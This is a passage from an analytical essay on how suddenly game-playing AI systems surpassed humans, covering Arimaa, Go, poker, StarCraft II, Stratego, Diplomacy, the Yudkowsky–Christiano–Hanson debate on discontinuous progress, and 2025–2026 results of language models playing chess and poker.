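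Three games are weak evidence, and a handicap stone is probably worth more rating points between very strong players, who rarely lose an advantage. But the comparison shows that how sudden the progress looks depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Grace had noted before AlphaGo existed that progress that slows down by one measure always speeds up by some other.

### Arimaa, chess and two-player poker

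SHARP gained more than 600 Elo points in two years of tests against its older versions. Wu notes that this implies it would win about 97% of games against the version from two years before. Its public rating rose less, by 370 points from 2012 to 2015. Chess programs improved by about 50 points a year over four decades, according to Grace. At that rate, SHARP's gain against its older versions equals about 12 years of progress in chess, and its gain in public rating equals about seven.

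The chess record is also unusually smooth. AI Impacts found that the ratings of the best programs never jumped by ten or more years' worth of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years, partly because the rating list had moved to faster computers. According to Grace's figures, this change raised the average program's rating by 120 points, more than two years' worth of progress.

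SHARP improved quickly, but in many steps, and the largest single change to its search added only 80 rating points. The match results changed far more abruptly. Humans beat the program Ziltoid 7–2 in 2014, and SHARP beat the human defenders 7–2 a year later. Going from two wins in nine games to seven takes a gain of about 435 points, close to the 400 that SHARP gained that year, so one very good year of ordinary programming could turn a heavy defeat into an equally heavy win.

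Two-player no-limit poker saw a similar reversal. Claudico lost to four specialists by 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand in 2015, and Libratus beat four specialists, two of them from the same group, by 147 thousandths in 2017. The swing of 239 thousandths is almost five times what professionals consider a sizable win rate. But two matches are too few to establish a trend. There is even less to compare Pluribus and AlphaStar with, so nobody can say how many years ahead of schedule they were, as one can for Go.

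### How long programs took to cross the human range

Another measure of suddenness is how long programs took to go from human beginner level to the level of the best players. Grace estimates that this took more than 30 years in Go. The first Go program dates from 1968, programs could beat beginners by 1987, and they passed the best players in 2017.

For StarCraft, Korzekwa estimates about 21 years from beginner to high professional level, ending with AlphaStar's win over MaNa in December 2018. This figure is less reliable because the starting date of 1998 comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and it refers to the original game, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II. AlphaStar's win also owed a lot to its speed.

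Even when a program takes many years to cross the range of human skill, it can cover the last part very quickly. On computer-go.info's scale, only two and two thirds stones separate the lowest professional grade from the highest, so a program that gains a stone a year will pass through all the professional grades in less than three years. Progress looked sudden to people who followed only even games against professionals, which programs lost for decades before they took over, but people who followed handicap games, in which the program got a head start, saw the gap close gradually. Brundage likewise suspected that human skill covers a fairly small part of the possible range.

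### Computing power and people

The systems used very different amounts of computing power. In the table, CPUs are general-purpose processors, GPUs are graphics processors, and a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour. The number of authors on each system's main paper is a rough guide to the size of its team.

| System | Hardware during play | Training or advance calculation | Authors |
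|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Ordinary desktop computer | Not known | 1 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan; 48 TPUs against Lee | 50 GPUs for about four weeks | 20 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 4.9 million games in three days; total hardware not known | 17 |
| Libratus | About 100 CPUs | About 15 million core-hours | 2 |
| Pluribus | 2 CPUs | 12,400 core-hours | 2 |
| AlphaStar | One desktop GPU | 32 TPUs for each of 12 programs, for 44 days | 42 |

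Pluribus is the clearest example of an advance that did not need a bigger machine than the one before, although AlphaGo and AlphaStar might suggest that every advance did. Its blueprint, the strategy it calculated before play, took eight days on one 64-core server. That was about 1/1,200 of the computing that Libratus had needed two years earlier, although Pluribus had five opponents instead of one. Most of the reduction came from better methods, especially a search that could stop before the end of the hand. Some also came from using a rougher blueprint.

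AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs to play a match, but that figure doesn't include the hardware used to train it. In training it played 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 150 moves a game, playing them one after another would have taken about nine years. DeepMind completed them in three days, so it must have run more than a thousand games at a time.

### How much of AlphaGo's jump was hardware

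Brundage argued in March 2016 that people should adjust AlphaGo's result for its hardware, data and staff before treating it as a leap in AI. He found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, while the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. The smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was rated around 2200, which he described as only slightly above the best earlier programs.

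"Slightly" understates the smallest AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone, which was rated 1929. The lead was about 270 points, which corresponds to winning 83% of games, even though this AlphaGo had just two seconds a move. But Brundage was right about the size of the hardware effect. The version that beat Fan was rated 3144, and limiting AlphaGo to one GPU removes more than three quarters of that version's lead over Crazy Stone. From one GPU to 280, AlphaGo gained a little over 100 points each time the number of GPUs doubled, much as older programs had improved with extra computing power.

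Hardware was not enough without the right program. Facebook's darkfmcts3 used up to 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine version of AlphaGo, but reached only 5 dan. Like AlphaGo, it had a neural network, which helped it gain two or three grades in a few months. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly also because of a neural network. So AlphaGo was the strongest of several programs that were improving quickly by using neural networks, and it had far more people and machines behind it.

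Brundage also suggested that the same project, started 10 or 20 years later, might have gone from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap, because it would have had much faster machines from the start. A field can therefore seem to progress slowly for years while hardware improves, then advance suddenly when a well-funded team finds the right method.

### Yudkowsky's case that progress can be abrupt

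Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence in a long-running argument with the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves so quickly that it outstrips the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to depend on much accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies.

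Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, replied that AlphaGo Zero had done without centuries of human knowledge of Go and become stronger. He added that a single lab had pulled far ahead with a simple design, and that in two years Go programs had gone from not coming close to beating a professional to being "so strongly superhuman they're not really bothering any more". He had expected such speed mainly from an AI that could improve itself, but AlphaGo Zero had advanced this fast without doing so.

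In a written exchange, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether small technical advances bring small gains in ability. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. In his view, all its parts had forerunners, but no series of programs led smoothly up to its strength.

DeepMind's own tests support him on the first point. Two simple changes to the design of AlphaGo Zero's network each added roughly 600 rating points, a large gain even if ratings based on games between programs exaggerate it.

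His other claims need more qualification. In 2013, programs given a four-stone head start were already beating top professionals, so they were closer to professional strength than he implied. DeepMind's lead over everyone else was brief. By 2019 Wu had released KataGo, which trained far more efficiently than AlphaGo Zero.

### Christiano's case that neglect explains the jump

Christiano thinks that Yudkowsky overestimates how far Go programs broke from the earlier trend. He expects that most reasonable curves plotting the strength of Go programs against time or research spending would have roughly predicted what happened when the work passed from single programmers to a large team. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argued that Go programs improved so fast because there had been extremely little investment in them. He expects fewer such jumps where companies already spend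 heavily, as he thinks they will on the most powerful AI.

The history of Go fits this. Of the 14 Go programs that Grace lists, individuals or pairs wrote nine, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and university groups wrote the other five. AlphaGo's team of 15 to 20 was many times larger. But Christiano admitted that he did not know the history of board-game programs in much detail, so he was partly predicting what the data would show.

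Chess is a good test of whether the method alone explains the jump in Go, because DeepMind used almost the same method in both games. If it did, AlphaZero should have been far ahead in chess too.

| Game | DeepMind's program | Strongest rival tested | Approximate lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero | Stockfish | 50–100 |
| Shogi | AlphaZero | Elmo | 400 |
| Go | AlphaGo, single machine | Crazy Stone | 960 |

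The lead in chess equals only one or two years of normal progress. Christiano's view predicts a small lead there, because programmers had worked on chess for decades and had already found most of the available gains. But chess programs also had good hand-written evaluation functions, which nobody could write for Go, and frequent draws in chess keep rating gaps small. The comparison therefore supports Christiano's view, but it does not show whether the larger advance in Go came from a lack of earlier investment or from a difficulty that the new method happened to solve.

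Pluribus is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view, because two researchers made a large advance with little computing power, although they built on more than a decade of work on poker. Christiano also suggested measuring progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a task falls. Pluribus needed far less than Libratus, even though it played a harder game, so progress between the two was very fast by that measure.

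Yudkowsky's main answer is that some technologies have thresholds. A nuclear pile just below criticality produces hardly any power, but one just above it behaves very differently, even if its builders added material gradually. Go ratings show only how one ability changed with better programs and more resources, so we cannot determine from them whether general intelligence has such a threshold.

### Whether Go says much about other abilities

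Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool of a kind computer science had produced before. Computers have long sorted lists and fitted statistical models far better than people can. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of such tools, so finding another is little evidence that a single system will soon do everything.

Hanson is right that superhuman skill at one game does not imply broad ability. But he gives too little weight to the progress within Go, where a simpler program replaced one with more hand-made parts and played better. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view. AlphaGo Zero's network is a modest example. Language models, which handle a very wide range of tasks with one basic design, are much stronger evidence that broad ability does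 not need many specialised parts.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether AlphaZero was a jump in the ability of one system to play several games. AI Impacts had not investigated this, and asked whether anyone had previously put much effort into improving that ability. It also argued that a single jump, even a large one, would give little indication of where to expect the next one.

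The four games are a biased sample. People remember them because AI won, and Grace warns that the best-known problems may be those where progress was unusually fast. She adds that easily measured abilities may improve faster, because programmers can see at once whether a change has helped. Wu could test a new version of SHARP in several hundred fast games, and DeepMind could play millions, with an exact result each time. The speed of progress in these games is therefore a better guide to other tasks with quick, reliable tests than to work where judging success is slow or difficult.

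## What the systems share, and how much strategic reasoning they show

The systems share no single method, so a single discovery does not explain why programs advanced so quickly in these four hard games. The table lists AlphaGo Zero separately because it used no human games.

| | SHARP | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | Pluribus | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
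| Players | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Human games used | Several thousand | 160,000 | None | None | 971,000 |
| Hand-written knowledge | Evaluation function and move generators | Input features and rollout patterns | Only the rules | A short list of bet sizes | The form of its strategy summaries |
| Neural networks | None | Policy and value | One combined network | None | Policy and value |
| Self-play | To test changes | After copying people | From the start | From the start | After copying people |
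| Search during play | Alpha-beta | Monte Carlo tree search | Monte Carlo tree search | Part of the way ahead, using CFR | None |

Even self-play took different forms in these systems. Wu used it to decide which changes to his program to keep. Pluribus used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) to compare each action with its alternatives, and Brown and Sandholm point out that self-play in Go and StarCraft II lacked this step. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, traces self-play back past AlphaGo to the earlier backgammon program TD-Gammon, and credits AlphaGo with combining self-play, tree search and deep learning.

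What all the programs had was cheap practice, with an exact result at the end of every game.

### Four parts of strategic reasoning

Strategic reasoning includes at least four abilities: looking ahead, judging who is better placed in the long run, allowing for what other players know, and adapting to a particular opponent. Games require these abilities to very different degrees. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, asked 15 AI researchers to rate the demands of several games from 0 to 5. Chess scored 4.9 for planning and 0.5 for reasoning about hidden information, while two-player poker scored 2.9 and 4.9.

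SHARP, AlphaGo and Pluribus looked ahead explicitly, comparing possible moves before choosing one. AlphaStar did not, but its training had given it habits that worked like long plans. Such habits are weakest in unfamiliar situations, and AlphaStar sometimes kept using a strategy that was clearly failing.

These programs also look ahead differently from the way people plan. A person usually starts with an aim and considers a few moves that serve it. Wu describes a 2009 attempt to write an Arimaa program that worked this way, matching patterns, following plans and examining as few as five moves in a position. It had little success, and SHARP won six years later with a much broader search.

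SHARP's long-term judgement came from Wu's own understanding of Arimaa, which he wrote out as rules. Wu could have had the program learn this judgement instead, since another programmer had shown in 2013 that a program could learn a strong evaluation function from expert games. AlphaGo's value network learned its judgement from the results of games, which makes it the clearest case of a program acquiring this ability. KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones shows that learned judgement can fail badly on positions that rarely occur in training.

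Only poker and StarCraft II, where cards or armies are hidden, tested whether a program could account for what its opponents know. Pluribus, the poker program, did this most thoroughly by planning for every hand it might hold, but it did not model its individual opponents and assumed that they played as it would.

None of the four programs adapted to its opponent in the way people do. Pluribus had a fixed strategy, and SHARP and AlphaGo searched the same way whoever they were playing. Brown and Sandholm noted in 2019 that people, by contrast, had learned with experience to beat the early StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs. They also suggested that Chris Ferguson may have lost less to Pluribus than Darren Elias partly because Ferguson folded more often in difficult, unfamiliar situations.

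Adapting to an opponent therefore matters less for winning than many players would have guessed, at least over a match of ordinary length. A program can beat experts with a fixed strategy if it has few weaknesses they can find during the match.

### Whether the methods were general

The best argument that these wins revealed general ways to learn strategy is that the programs needed little instruction. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings, and MuZero learned them without using the rules in its search. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that learning from rewards can produce new knowledge because it favours whatever works, even if no person has tried it. One of its examples is Libratus, which beat poker specialists with bets much larger than the pot, a tactic not then part of top-level play.

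However, the training method carried over from game to game without any of the learned skill. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, and its chess network could not have played a legal game of Go. The method also depended on fixed rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as the computers could run. A government planning a negotiation has none of these. It cannot replay the talks a million times, and its members may disagree about whether the talks succeeded. AlphaStar suggests that the method had limits even within games, since DeepMind could not make the system strong without replays of human games.

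Both arguments hold for the systems of 2015–2019. They differ on how far the method could reach, and later programs provide some evidence on that.

### Stratego

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights another piece. Pluribus could track all 1,326 pairs of cards a player might hold, but a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, so the search methods from poker were impractical.

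DeepMind's first answer was to do without search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe DeepNash, which learned entirely by self-play. To stop it from going round in circles, they changed the reward so that each player lost points for moving away from a reference strategy:

adjusted reward = game reward − *η* log(*p*/*p*₀) + *η* log(*q*/*q*₀)

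Here *p* is the probability that the player gave to the action it took, *p*₀ is the probability of that action in the reference strategy, and *q* and *q*₀ are the corresponding probabilities for the opponent. The constant *η* sets the strength of the pull. With this change, learning settles at a fixed point, which becomes the new reference strategy, and the process repeats.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. The table shows their example, with *η* = 0.2, extended by two rounds.

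| | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 90% | 26% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the main website for Stratego, and reached third place. That put it among the experts but did not show that it was the strongest player.

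Three years later, a university team's program, Ataraxos, restored search by adding a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). Before each move, the program samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves against each arrangement and estimates the results. It then makes one more learning update, as if the results had come from training, but uses that update only for the current decision.

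Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned $100 for each win on top of a $1,000 fee. If the two had been equally strong, the program would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. These results are good evidence that it was superhuman on average, though 20 games could easily miss a rare weakness.

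The same design also beat three leading players at Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. It set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game that sets one player against two. Training the Stratego program cost only a few thousand dollars.

Another result bears on whether AlphaStar needed human games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play a real-time strategy game with a hidden map, using plain self-play and rewards only for wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second score alone could conceivably be luck, but the program also led the public rankings for ten weeks in a row. The result shows that neither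 real-time play nor a hidden map makes human replays necessary, though it does not prove that AlphaStar could have managed without them, because Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II.

These successes greatly extend the method's range, but all occurred under the same conditions. Straka and colleagues used a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames a second. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

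### Diplomacy

Diplomacy does not meet one of those conditions. Seven players negotiate in private and then move at once, and it is hard to do well without allies. A program can simulate the moves but not what people will believe or whom they will trust.

Meta's program Cicero combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planner that predicted the other players' moves. Its developers included Noam Brown, who had worked on Pluribus, and David Wu, who had written SHARP. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this human-level performance, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

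Self-play alone was not enough for this, because copies of a program can settle on conventions that work among themselves but make no sense to a human partner. Cicero therefore learned from records of human games and messages, and its planner kept its moves close to those people would make, which helped it cooperate with them in Diplomacy. AlphaStar's training also penalized departures from human play, which helped the program discover good strategies in StarCraft II.

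### From game search to reasoning models

Libratus owed most of its strength at poker to recalculating its strategy during the hand. In a 2024 talk, after joining OpenAI, Brown said that letting a poker program compute for 20 seconds had helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He argued that language models should also spend longer on hard questions.

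OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, put this into practice by writing out a long line of reasoning before answering. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning and found that its accuracy in mathematics rose both with more training and with more time spent on each answer.

Reasoning models resemble game search only loosely. AlphaGo examined only legal positions and tracked how well each move had done. A reasoning model writes text and may spot a mistake and try another approach, but any step can be wrong. Brown's figure also comes from poker, where the program had an exact model of the game.

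Mathematics suits this kind of training because a computer can check the result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had rewarded a model for reaching known correct answers, and that the model's score on a competition for American school students had risen from 15.6% to 71%. DeepMind's AlphaProof was closer to AlphaZero. It searched for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary prose. AI systems have since been used on research problems.

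This is the best evidence that the lessons from games applied more generally. It also fits the narrower view, because a proof checker provides fixed rules and clear rewards, as a game does. The sceptics wrongly assumed that few important problems outside games have these features.

### How well language models play

Language models offer a different test of strategic reasoning because they have learned from a vast range of text, and nobody has to build a new program for each game. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened Game Arena, a platform where models play one another. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes an announcement that the models played games "not very well atm". OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition, according to Chessdom.

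The chess test gives a model the position and the moves so far as text. It does not list the legal moves, and a model loses the game if it fails to produce a legal one within four attempts. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested models available in February 2026 this way. The best ones needed a second attempt less than once every five games, while the weakest often needed more than ten retries in a single game. In games with many retries, only 10–20% of them came in the first half, probably because the models had memorised standard openings. Kelly writes that language models play chess by pattern recognition and "intuition" instead of calculating through millions of positions. The illegal moves support this, and show that models can break the rules when a position doesn't fit a pattern they have learned.

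In poker, each pair of models played 20,000 hands of the two-player no-limit game, in matches of 100 hands. The organisers dealt every set of cards twice, with the seats swapped. To let the models adapt to their opponents, they also revealed both players' cards after each hand and provided a record of the match so far. The total winnings do not separate this ability to adapt from good play in general. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 0.466 big blinds per hand. GPT-5 mini lost 0.949 big blinds per hand, more than it would have lost by folding every hand.

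Plomecka and colleagues published newer results in November 2026, covering 39 models and ten games. The table gives some of their ratings for chess and two-player poker. Each scale sets the weakest model at 0, so the ratings cannot be compared across the two columns or with human ratings.

| Model | Chess rating | Chess rank (of 39) | Poker rating | Poker rank (of 28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1 | Not tested | – |
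| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 2 | 353 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 3 | 439 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1343 | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 13 | 417 | 2 |
| o3 | 931 | 17 | 333 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 38 | 352 | 12 |

Progress in chess has been fast. o3 won the exhibition, but little more than a year later, by these ratings, it would score less than two points in a hundred games against Gemini 4 Carbon.

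Skill at one game is a poor guide to skill at another. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranks sixth in chess and last in poker, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranks second from last in chess but in the top half in poker. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first overall but last in one of the other board games. If strategic reasoning were a single ability that language models had picked up from text, their rankings should be more consistent across games.

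The results also give mixed support to Brown's argument about thinking time. Plomecka and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall ratings were almost equal. Opus 5 wrote 1.7 to 2.9 times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the board games other than chess, and won those match-ups. Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining, and won both. But across models in chess, the amount of text was a poor guide to strength. Claude Fable 5.2 used about 2,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per move and was rated 1315, while o3 used 19,600 and was rated 931.

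The ten games do not include Go or StarCraft II, so the tests do not show how well language models play them compared with AlphaGo and AlphaStar. In poker, specialised programs such as GTO Wizard AI still played better than language models in 2026.

The gap in chess depends partly on training. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a language model that learned from the results of chess searches. Its makers repeated this process, as in AlphaGo Zero's training, and over seven rounds Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the scale of the chess server Lichess. That was more than 600 points above one leading general model and more than 450 above another, although those two models had each played only 32 games. Queen was still weaker than Lc0, an AlphaZero-style program. Queen's makers attributed this to the difficulty of expressing in words what a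 chess network has learned.
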